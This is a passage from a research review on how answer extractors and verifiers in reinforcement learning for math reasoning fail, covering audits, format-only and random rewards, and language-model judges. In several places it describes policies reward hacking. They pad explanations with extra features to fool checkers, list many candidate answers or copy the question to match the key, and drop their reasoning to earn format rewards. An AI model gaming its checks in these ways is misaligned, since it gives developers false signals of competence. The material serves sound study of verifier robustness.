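The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall checkers by citing seven or eight features when about three mattered. The sufficiency checker gave a score of 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score was 0.667. The outcome checker failed because almost every response named the right decision, so rewards were equal in 137 of the 150 steps and the policy learned nothing from those steps.

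Extraction noise is the closest match to a faulty answer reader. Here, the checker randomly flipped whether it counted each of ten features as cited. With a 15% chance of a flip per feature, it misread at least one feature in about 80% of responses. No policy could exploit these errors, but they did more than slow training, since the model finished the 150 steps below its starting score. The score in one run at that noise level fell to 0.083 when the team removed a limit on the size of updates.

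Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. Checkers that misranked explanations did harm, and those that also scored too high did more. The outdated policy gave explanations the wrong scores but mostly ranked them correctly, and GRPO uses little besides the ranking.

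A second implementation reproduced the types of failure but not their size. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original setup, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs. The team tested whether numerical precision, adapter size or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. This kind of audit may therefore predict that a checker will encourage padding, but not how much accuracy could be lost.

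## Audits of the programs that read math answers

The experiments above used checkers that were exact except for planted errors. Audits look for errors in checkers that people use, by running the checkers on a fixed set of answers and comparing the results with each other or with an independent judgement. In math, most errors arise when the program locates the final answer or compares it with the answer key.

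### How extractors find an answer

Six kinds of extractor are common, and one response can show how much they differ. Suppose a model writes this about Katy's coffee, where the key is 42:

> `Sugar makes up \boxed{7/20} of the mixture, so the answer is 42 teaspoons. #### 42 teaspoons of sugar and 78 cups of water make 120.`

| Extractor | What it returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Last `\boxed{}` | 7/20 | 0 |
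| Number after `####` | 42 | 1 |
| Text inside answer tags | nothing | 0 |
| Text after "the answer is", up to the period | 42 teaspoons | 1 if the checker removes units |
| Last number in the response | 120 | 0 |
| Search for the key anywhere in the text | 42 | 1 |

The response is right, but only two of the six extractors are certain to reward it. If the model instead confuses sugar with water and writes, "Katy used 78 teaspoons of sugar, which leaves 42 cups of water," the answer is wrong, but 42 is the last number. The last-number extractor therefore rewards it, as does the search for the key anywhere in the text. The other four find no answer. Searching the whole text is the loosest rule, because a response could earn the reward by restating the question if the key were a number in it, such as 7 or 120.

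Coding choices can also make an extractor misread or miss an answer. A pattern that stops at the first closing brace cuts `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` short, so the extractor has to count braces. The GSM8K reward code in XTuner, an open-source training library, searches only the last 300 characters because pattern matching on long text is slow. It would miss a correctly marked answer if the model wrote a long check afterward.

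Developers also disagree about which answer format to use for the same benchmark. In GSM8K answers, XTuner looks for the hash signs by default, while EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, looks for a boxed answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* simplifies the grading code for Qwen2.5-Math and parses only the boxed format.

Other extractors try several rules in order. For questions without answer options, Lyu's extractor tries the last box, then the text after the last "the answer is" or "final answer is", then the text after the last "answer:", and returns nothing if all three fail. Fallbacks like these recover correct answers, but they can also extract an answer from text that never gives a final one. In Lyu's pilot on multiple-choice questions, this happened in 10.0% of the base model's outputs and 4.2% of the trained model's.

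### One set of outputs, several scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the extractor alone can change a score. Qwen3-8B answered each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and Verma ran three extractors on the same responses. Taking the last number gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after `####` gave 87.87%. The third extractor, which looked for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation before falling back on the last number, gave 54.59%. Its patterns sometimes matched intermediate arithmetic, so it returned the wrong number without reaching the fallback. The comparison does not establish which score is closest to the model's true accuracy, because the last-number rule can also mark wrong answers correct.

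An extractor can't recover an answer if the token limit cuts off the response before the model gives one. When Verma limited the same model to 256 tokens, the limit cut off 59.2% of responses and accuracy was 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, it cut off 0.2% and accuracy was 93.18%. Auditors who ignore truncation can therefore mistake the effect of a short token limit for a fault in the extractor.

The widely used lm-evaluation-harness supplies two GSM8K readers, called strict-match and flexible-extract. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared them with other methods on five reasoning models. Four of the models show the pattern:

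| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strict-match | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| flexible-extract | 33.3% | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% |
| Expanded list of answer phrases | 89.6% | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Prompt requests a format | 93.5% | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% |
| Model restates its answer | 95.0% | 91.1% | 76.0% | 91.1% |

The small Llama model scores 36 points above Qwen3-32B with the flexible reader but 26 points below it with the expanded list of phrases, so a flexible reader does not guarantee a fair comparison. Dollar signs, commas and periods may explain part of the failure, since the team had to adapt its own phrase patterns to handle them.

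For the last row, Jo and colleagues gave each model its question and reasoning again, followed by the word "Answer:", and read the short reply. This method works with many formats, but the reply can differ from the answer in the original response, or give an answer when the original reasoning stopped too early.

Developers had run into this problem before RLVR became popular. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on the open models of that name, reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, models often ignored the answer format shown in the worked examples. The team had found answers by looking for a fixed closing sentence, a convention from the earlier model Minerva. Adding two fallbacks, the last answer in brackets and the text between the last two dollar signs, raised some scores by up to 10 points.

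### Comparing the answer with the key

If the answer key is 1/2 and the model answers 0.5, a string comparison fails unless the normaliser has a rule for this case. A numerical comparison succeeds, but the method needs a tolerance for rounded decimals, such as 1/3 written as 0.333333. A symbolic comparison parses both answers as expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero, so it needs a parser that can handle whatever notation the model used.

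Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents failures in how the company's public leaderboard extracted, parsed and compared answers. The leaderboard tested models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems and required them to state answers in the Minerva sentence. Its old checker found no answer in a response that ended with `\boxed{5} cars`, parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and treated "k = 1" and "1" as different answers.

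In February 2025 Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models with its own checker, Math-Verify. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually boxed their answers and the old checker could not read boxes. Hugging Face says the change corrects earlier underestimates but gives no count of wrong answers that the new checker accepts. One of its examples lists 4 as Math-Verify's reading of a boxed 41, which is either a typo or a misreading.

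According to its documentation, Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* tries its search patterns from the most specific answer format to the most general and prefers matches near the end of the text. It returns the first match it can convert into an expression for SymPy, a Python algebra library. It then compares strings, numbers and expressions, with special rules for sets, intervals and matrices.

One of these rules exists to prevent reward hacking. Math-Verify rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 when the answer key is the interval (1, 2), although both describe the same numbers, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it from the question and earn the reward. The documentation also recommends stricter settings for training than for evaluation. The training settings turn off the repair of malformed LaTeX, so the model must write valid LaTeX to earn the reward.

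### Rewriting the answer key

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited checkers without using model outputs. The method rewrites an answer key in a way that cannot change its value, for example by adding a period or replacing `\frac` with the equivalent command `\dfrac`. The checker then compares the rewrite with the original key. Any rejection must be a false negative, so neither a person nor another model has to judge the answer. The method also tests rewrites that do change the value, such as adding 1, and any the checker accepts are false positives.

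Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answer keys and collected 307,420 verdicts. About 3,000 keys came from existing datasets, and Xin generated the rest to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals. Xin scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, and counted crashes separately from rejections.

| Checker | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | Main cause of failure |
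|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 28,570 | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | Crashes |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation |

Most failures came from formatting rather than mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of them in the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify, which rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a period was added. The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites that switched between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5, and the plain configuration of Math-Verify rejected 19.1%. The cascade never rejected an equivalent answer it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites. If the training software gives no reward after a crash,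 these also become false negatives.

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the checkers are described as handling different forms, so the percentages have different denominators. Without the synthetic keys, the range narrows to 57.5%–88.3%, and the cascade overtakes the string normaliser.

The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 rewrites. This figure includes 8,313 rewrites outside the plain configuration's stated scope. Two kinds of these, unreduced fractions and fractions written with a different LaTeX command, account for roughly 5,950 of the 15,600 disagreements. Xin calls the LaTeX-only configuration the library's default, but Hugging Face documents a default that reads both LaTeX and plain expressions. Hugging Face also warns that the LaTeX reader ignores formulas outside math delimiters such as dollar signs. The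 audit therefore shows that configuration matters a great deal, but it does not measure the error rate of Math-Verify in its documented default.

The most striking false positive came from the cascade's numerical step. It accepts an answer x for a key k if

$$|x-k| \le 10^{-4}\,|k|$$

The tolerance is 0.01% of the key, so 0.333333 counts as 1/3. It also lets 10,001 count as 10,000, and for a key of 1,000,000 it accepts anything within 100. The cascade accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers overall, including all 206 with keys of 10,000 or more and none with smaller keys.

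This window is a thousand times narrower than the 10% margin that stalled training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, which makes it harder for a policy to hit by guessing. Xin did not train a model against it, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

### Right answers among the rejections

Real responses contain errors and notations that a list of rewrites may not cover. For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 math problems. They graded the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in RLVR, and kept the roughly 226,000 boxed answers that it rejected. Two language models then regraded these answers. Both accepted about 87,000 of them (38.5%), which the team counted as wrongly rejected. In a manual check of 200 of these, 99.5% were correct.

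The 38% figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although the paper's abstract applies it to model-generated responses in general. The false negative rate, which is the share of all correct answers that were rejected, must be much lower. With about a million responses in total, it would be around 10% if the checker accepted nearly all the others and they were correct. This rough estimate fits the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, in which rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct math answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

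The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary language, where either the answer key or the response included words and the other had only a number or formula. Differences in formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. Xu and colleagues started from boxed answers, so their count leaves out right answers that the model never boxed. It also leaves out any right answer that one of the two models did not label as correct.

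### What a policy can learn from these errors

A strict extractor pushes the policy towards the format it accepts, and its false negatives tend to disappear once the policy has adapted. Until then, they can remove much of the training signal. In one GRPO run, Xu and colleagues found that Prime Verifier rejected every response to 50% of the prompts in early training, while the language models rejected every response to only 35%. The other 15% of the prompts each had at least one right response, but the policy learned nothing from them.

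A loose extractor reduces this loss but lets a policy earn rewards without solving the problem. If the extractor accepts the correct answer anywhere in the text, the policy can list many possible answers. The last-number rule makes that tactic harder because it checks only the final number.

An audit measures errors on a fixed sample of responses, but training changes the responses, so the audit cannot show which opportunities for reward hacking a policy will find. In the run by Chang and colleagues, training removed nearly all of the strict reader's failures to extract an answer, so an audit of the original model would have overstated how often the reader rejected responses after training.

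False positives can change in the opposite direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that made no false positives on MATH-500, a standard test set, while rejecting 10.4% of right answers. This is good evidence about ordinary attempts at those problems, but the sample may contain none of the odd outputs that a policy would write once they earned rewards. Their survey also describes a checker that works without answer keys and whose rejection rate for wrong responses fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Gupta and Joshi suspect that audits of fixed outputs understate how often policies produce exploitable false positives, but note that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

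Xu and colleagues regraded responses from models during training to look for false negatives, which are correct answers marked wrong. By the end of training, 46.7% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced at least one false negative. They attribute the rise to the policy exploring new answer formats. However, the count is cumulative and can only go up, so it doesn't show that the checker's error rate increased.

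## Training experiments that pay for format alone

Several teams have gone beyond audits and trained models with a checker that rewards any answer in the right place, whether or not it matches the answer key. For Katy's problem, a boxed 57 gets the same reward as a boxed 42. The checker's J is the share of right responses that have a box minus the share of wrong responses that have one. If right responses have a box more often, rewarding boxes should raise accuracy at first. Once every response has a box, J is 0 and there is no learning signal.

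### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept everything else the same. They used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and no penalty for diverging from the reference model. The training problems were competition mathematics from the DeepScaleR dataset. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows the gain from each reward after 300 steps.

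| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains at least one box that isn't empty | 13.8 |

Rewarding boxed answers regardless of correctness produced almost half of the gain from rewarding correct answers. It also did worse than random rewards, but that ranking depends on the training step. At step 150, the format run scored 71.4%, 22 points above the start, and the random run scored 65.0%. The format run's score apparently fell afterwards.

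Other figures for the format reward have also been published. A blog summary of *Spurious Rewards* from 1 June 2025 gives gains of 16.4 points for format and 28.8 for ground truth. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the baselines in such papers, quote an abstract that also gives 16.4. The preprint of 12 June gives 13.8 and 29.1. Most of the other gains also changed, by up to 1.6 points, which looks more like new measurements than a correction to one number. An earlier Interconnects post by a co-author, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives 19.8 and 24.6. The format gain is therefore 47%, 57% or 80% of the ground-truth gain, depending on the version. The difference between 13.8 and 16.4 points is 13 problems out of 500, which is less than the change in the format run between step 150 and the end.

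On AIME 2024, a much harder contest with 30 problems, the format reward added 10.3 points and the ground-truth reward added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, the ground-truth reward did clearly better than the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with the format reward. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly gained little or got worse when the reward ignored correctness.

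### What the box brought with it

Much of the difference comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's unusual tendency to write Python code and generate the output itself, without running the code. It did this in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. By step 150, the format reward had raised the share of responses with code to 93%. The model switched from plain language to code on 152 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.7% to 78.3%. Those problems account for about 83 of the 110 right answers that the run had gained by then.

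To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues rewarded a boxed answer only if the response did not contain the word "python". With this restriction, the format reward no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code in 98% of its responses and is less accurate when it does, lost accuracy under the plain format reward but gained 8.9 points under the restricted one.

Rewarding the word "python" alone also raised the accuracy of the Qwen2.5-Math models. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, rewarding the same word ruined the models because the responses that contained it also contained invented results. The effect of rewarding a format therefore depends on the kind of response that already uses it.

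The team got similar gains without training. When they made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15.0 points, while that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by 21.6. Their later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points compared with the default prompt, a larger gain than 300 steps of training with the format reward produced.

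### Learning to finish

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that training on a single problem could match training on 1,209 problems. To see how much of the improvement came from learning the answer format, they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward of 1 whenever the checker could parse a final answer, correct or not. The table shows the scores after training on the 1,209 problems.

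| Benchmark | Untrained | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 45.9% | 50.6% | 79% |
| MATH-500 | 36.0% | 65.0% | 73.6% | 77% |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68% |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 17.6% | 32.4% | 39% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 22% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 15% |

Training on the single problem gave almost the same results on MATH-500: 65.4% with the format reward and 72.8% with the correctness reward. Format accounts for most of the gain on the easier tests but little of it on AIME. The team reported whichever checkpoint had the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates every run's scores.

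Under the format reward, the share of MATH-500 responses with a boxed answer rose from 60% to 94%. If the newly boxed answers had been correct as often as the earlier ones, accuracy would have reached about 56%, so boxing could explain about 20 points of the 29-point gain in accuracy. The other 9 points came from a higher share of boxed answers being correct.

Responses without a box rarely contained a right answer. QwQ-32B, a language model used as a judge, looked for the right answer anywhere in the response and found it in 35.8% of cases before training, while the rule-based checker accepted 36.0%. The two figures stayed within 3.4 points of each other at the five later steps checked in the one-problem run with the correctness reward. One likely reason is that the untrained model often got stuck repeating itself at the end of a response. This happened in about 40% of cases, compared with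 about 20% for the 7B version and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For these Qwen models, learning to write a box was partly a matter of learning to finish the response.

These figures also give a rough J of 0.6 for the format reward, since nearly all the right responses had a box and so did about 37% of the wrong ones. The reward therefore carries a good deal of information about correctness, even though it doesn't use an answer key.

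Wang and colleagues found two other ways to get much of the same improvement. In one, they trained the model for 20 steps with no reward, using only a term that encourages more varied output, and it reached 63.4% on MATH-500. Accuracy soon fell to zero when they continued that training. In the other, they put one solved problem in the prompt without any training, and the model scored 59.0%.

### The first fifteen steps

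Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, followed the timing more closely. Their format check was stricter and required a box whose contents SymPy could parse as mathematics. An empty box or a malformed expression such as `x +* 2` got no reward. For the first 15 steps or so, a Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on this reward improved about as fast as one trained on correct answers, and both made more than 85% of their total improvement in that time. The format-trained model then barely improved, even after 100 steps. Xiaomi reported a similar start for its MiMo model, whose first training steps mainly fitted its output to the answer extractor.

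An early rise and a plateau are what a falling J predicts. The team also repeated the comparison on five other base models, with these average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023:

| Model | Untrained | Format reward | Correctness reward | Format's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
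| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama 3.1) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |

One AIME problem moves these averages by 1.1 points, so small differences mean little. A score of 0.3% is very unlikely to reflect the ability of a model built for mathematics, and the last row probably reflects output that the checker could not parse. Still, all six models gained, including three from outside the Qwen family. They had all received extra training in mathematics, unlike most of the models that failed to gain in *Spurious Rewards*. Specialisation in mathematics may therefore matter more than model family.

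The gain from format training also depends on how the model picks tokens during the test. When it always picks the most likely token, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 50.8% on MATH-500 before format training, and format training on the MATH problems adds 22 points. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, it scores 61.7% before format training and gains 8.4 points. In the sampled test, the share of well-formatted responses rose from 87.3% to 96.3%. If well-formatted responses were correct as often as before, this increase would account for about 6 of the 8.4 points.

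Reinforcement learning was not essential either. When Xin and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on only those of its own responses that had the right format, it reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for format training with GRPO. Fine-tuning on written reference solutions lowered accuracy to 51.3%. The model also had the necessary knowledge before format training, since it solved 94.0% of MATH-500 with 64 attempts per problem both before and after.

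To get past the plateau, the team added a reward for length. If x is the response's length as a fraction of the limit and p is the preferred fraction, usually 0.5, then

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & x > p \end{cases}$$

The reward combined format and length, and a badly formatted response could not earn a positive total. Training with this reward brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to an average of 56.8%, compared with 53.0% when the reward was based on correct answers. The length reward declined once a response passed length p. This decline matters because a reward that kept growing with length led the model to write until it hit the limit. By step 54 of training with that reward, the limit cut off 52.9% of responses, and accuracy fell sharply.

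### Models that already follow the format

If format training mainly teaches a model to finish and to mark its answer, it should do little for a model that already does both. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, where all six models had already been instruction-tuned. Their method, RENT, rewards a model for being confident in its output, and they used a format-only reward to check that RENT did more than improve the format of answers.

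| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after format reward | GPQA before | GPQA after format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14.7% | 15.0% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6% | 53.3% | 20.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 54.8% | 55.8% | 24.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 74.4% | 75.6% | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2% | 77.4% | 31.1% | 33.8% |
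| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.4% | 87.3% | 22.5% | 34.0% |

The gains on MATH-500 range from 0.3 to 3.9 points. Most are larger on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Five of the models started below 25%, which suggests that some of their responses gave no readable choice. A format reward can raise such a score towards 25% just by getting the model to pick a letter.

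Even these gains may not come from the format reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random rewards, and its score on each of their five tests was within 0.4 points of its score after format training.

### A model that format training ruined

A small 2026 experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, 100 GSM8K problems and one random seed. The prompt asked for step-by-step work with the final answer inside a pair of tags, but the reward depended only on the tags. Over 100 training steps, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy, measured by the last number in the response, fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy was already down to 0.060 at step 20.

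Before training, the tags carried almost no information about whether this model's answers were right. In another run of the same experiment, 41.7% of the model's responses before training had the tags, and 10.0% had the right answer inside them. The last-number reader found a right answer in about 26% of responses. By these figures, about 38% of the right responses and 43% of the wrong ones had tags, so J was about −0.05. The sample is too small to be sure of J's sign, but J was far below the 0.6 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

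The experimenter argues that once almost every response earns the reward, no signal remains to preserve accuracy. That explains why the model didn't recover, but not the initial collapse, most of which happened before compliance was complete. The reward may also have favoured short guesses. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, so a worked solution could run out of room before the closing tag, while a bare number in tags would always fit. Nobody has tested this on this model.

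A format-only reward gives correctly formatted responses the same score whether or not they show the working. It therefore helps when the responses that earn it are mostly finished, competent solutions, as with Qwen2.5-Math, but can ruin a model when the easiest way to earn it is to leave out the working.

### Clipping, contamination or a strong model

Unlike a format reward, a random reward doesn't favour any kind of response. Its J is 0, so the theory of random errors predicts no systematic change, yet it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points. Researchers have offered three explanations, each with some experimental support.

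Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule by which GRPO limits the size of an update. For each token, let R be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(RA,\ \operatorname{clip}(R,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where A is the advantage and ε is usually a small number such as 0.2. Random rewards make A average zero, so without clipping the expected update is zero too. Clipping removes some updates that would carry a token further from its old probability, but leaves those that bring it back. If μ is the average size of the positive part of A, the expected gradient becomes

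$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}\begin{cases} +\nabla R & R < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & 1-\varepsilon \le R \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\nabla R & R > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clipping could push down a token with a probability of 0.85 only if that probability rose above 1.02, which is impossible. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. On this account, training reinforces behaviors that are already common in the model, and for Qwen2.5-Math that means writing code.

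*Spurious Rewards* tested whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards by turning it off in three ways. Random rewards increased both code use and accuracy with clipping, but brought no reliable improvement without it. Two of the methods also changed the batch sizes and made only one-eighth as many updates, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. The third only deleted the clipping term, but its results varied widely between seeds, and some runs reached high accuracy. The 2025 preprint left the exact mechanism to future work, while the 2026 conference abstract presents clipping as the explanation.

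Gains from rewarding form do not require clipping. Xin and colleagues made one update per batch, so clipping rarely took effect. When they disabled it, their format-and-length reward still brought the average to 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with clipping.

A second explanation is that Qwen2.5 saw the test problems before reinforcement learning began (contamination). Gupta and Joshi describe a test that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.80%. The same study generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on them. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math's own technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026)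 proposes that random, incorrect and format-only rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

The reconstruction test is strong evidence that the model has memorized the problems, but weaker evidence that recall produces the gains. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, where a memorized answer would be wrong. But it stops writing code when the same problem is told as a different story, so its use of code may depend on familiar wording. A failure on new arithmetic problems could also mean that the model has no useful habit for training to amplify on that task.

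There is direct evidence that contamination does not fully explain the gains from format rewards. Xin and colleagues tested their models on AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench, which they regard as uncontaminated. Format training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on these benchmarks from 5.2% to 14.6%, and training on correct answers raised it to 16.3%.

The third explanation is that any sufficiently strong model can benefit from spurious rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, its proponents calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and they find that spurious rewards improve models outside the Qwen family. Xin and colleagues' results with six base models fit this view, although they used format rewards rather than random ones. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.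 The explanations can also each be partly true, since clipping could be how training brings out what a model already knows from contaminated data.

### Format as a bonus

In practice, developers more often add a format bonus to a reward for correctness. If c is 1 for a right answer, f is 1 for the right format and λ is the weight of the bonus, the reward is

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,c + \lambda f$$

Suppose the policy can either work a problem out or guess. Working is right with probability p₁ and ends in the right format with probability f₁, and guessing has the probabilities p₂ and f₂. Guessing earns more on average when

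$$\lambda\,(f_2 - f_1) > (1-\lambda)(p_1 - p_2)$$

If working through the problem and guessing produce the format equally often, the bonus doesn't favor guessing. It can favor guessing when working makes the format less likely, for instance because long solutions hit the token limit. With f₁ = 0.6, f₂ = 1 and λ = 0.1, guessing earns more reward on average if working improves the chance of a right answer by less than 4.4 percentage points. With equal weights on correctness and format, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the threshold is 40 points.

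A format bonus can also increase format compliance without visible harm. With a reward of 70% correctness and 30% format, the 0.5B model that collapsed under the pure format reward improved its accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325 and its format compliance from 0.390 to 0.838. Under a correctness reward that accepted the right number anywhere in the text, accuracy rose about as much, to 0.335, but use of the tags fell to 0.062.

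Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, examined how such a bonus affects reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, for example, this is the last three numbers, so the length is 3. Each list had between 5 and 16 entries and exactly one longest increasing subsequence. The model had to give both the length and the positions, so the experimenters could check whether a correct length came from a correct solution.

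When the researchers rewarded only the right length, the model dropped its reasoning within a few updates and wrote terse answers. After they added a format bonus with a weight of 0.1 for a reasoning block and valid answer fields, and raised the response limit from 2,048 to 7,680 tokens, responses stayed about as long as before training. The trained model's most common answer over 256 attempts was right more often than the untrained model's, but the trained model still seldom found the exact sequence.

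Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict each model's numerical answers from simple features of the list, such as its length and its longest rising run. These features explained almost none of the variation in the untrained model's answers, but 74% after training on the length alone and 87% after training with the bonus. The bonus preserved the appearance of reasoning, but the answers followed shortcuts at least as closely as they did without it. Rewarding the exact sequence worked better, raising the share of lists for which the model's most common sequence was correct from about 8% to 42%.

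Rewarding a preliminary step can lead a model to stop there instead of completing the task. In activity scheduling, the model must choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap, and a standard method begins by sorting them by finishing time. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, the model gave the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Adding equally weighted rewards for the answer and the sequence restored accuracy. When they rewarded sorting first and correct answers afterwards, the model recovered after 10 updates of sorting, but after 30 it could no longer improve even on its training problems.

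## Training with a language model as the judge

A rule-based checker recognises only the forms of an answer that its programmers anticipated. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of a correct answer of 45° that the checker rejects because the answer key is π/4. A language model can recognise that the two are equal, so developers began to use one as the checker, usually by showing it the key and the policy's answer and asking for a verdict. But such a judge may also accept answers that no rule-based checker would accept, such as a single opening brace.

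### What rules miss and judges recognise

Huang and colleagues tested both kinds of checker on 8,000 responses to problems from four math training sets. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong. On a sample of 1,000 responses, its labels agreed closely with those of two people (Cohen's kappa was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

The table shows the recall of three rule-based checkers, which is the share of right answers they accept, on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column shows recall on a separate set of general science questions.

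| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was at least 98% everywhere. Recall was lower for stronger policies, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

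The team then gave language models the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, about one in six of which were correct. A general-purpose reasoning model with 7 billion parameters accepted 59% of the correct responses, and 79% of the responses it accepted were correct. The best judge, general-verifier, a small model fine-tuned for this task, accepted 86% of the correct responses, and 90% of those it accepted were correct.

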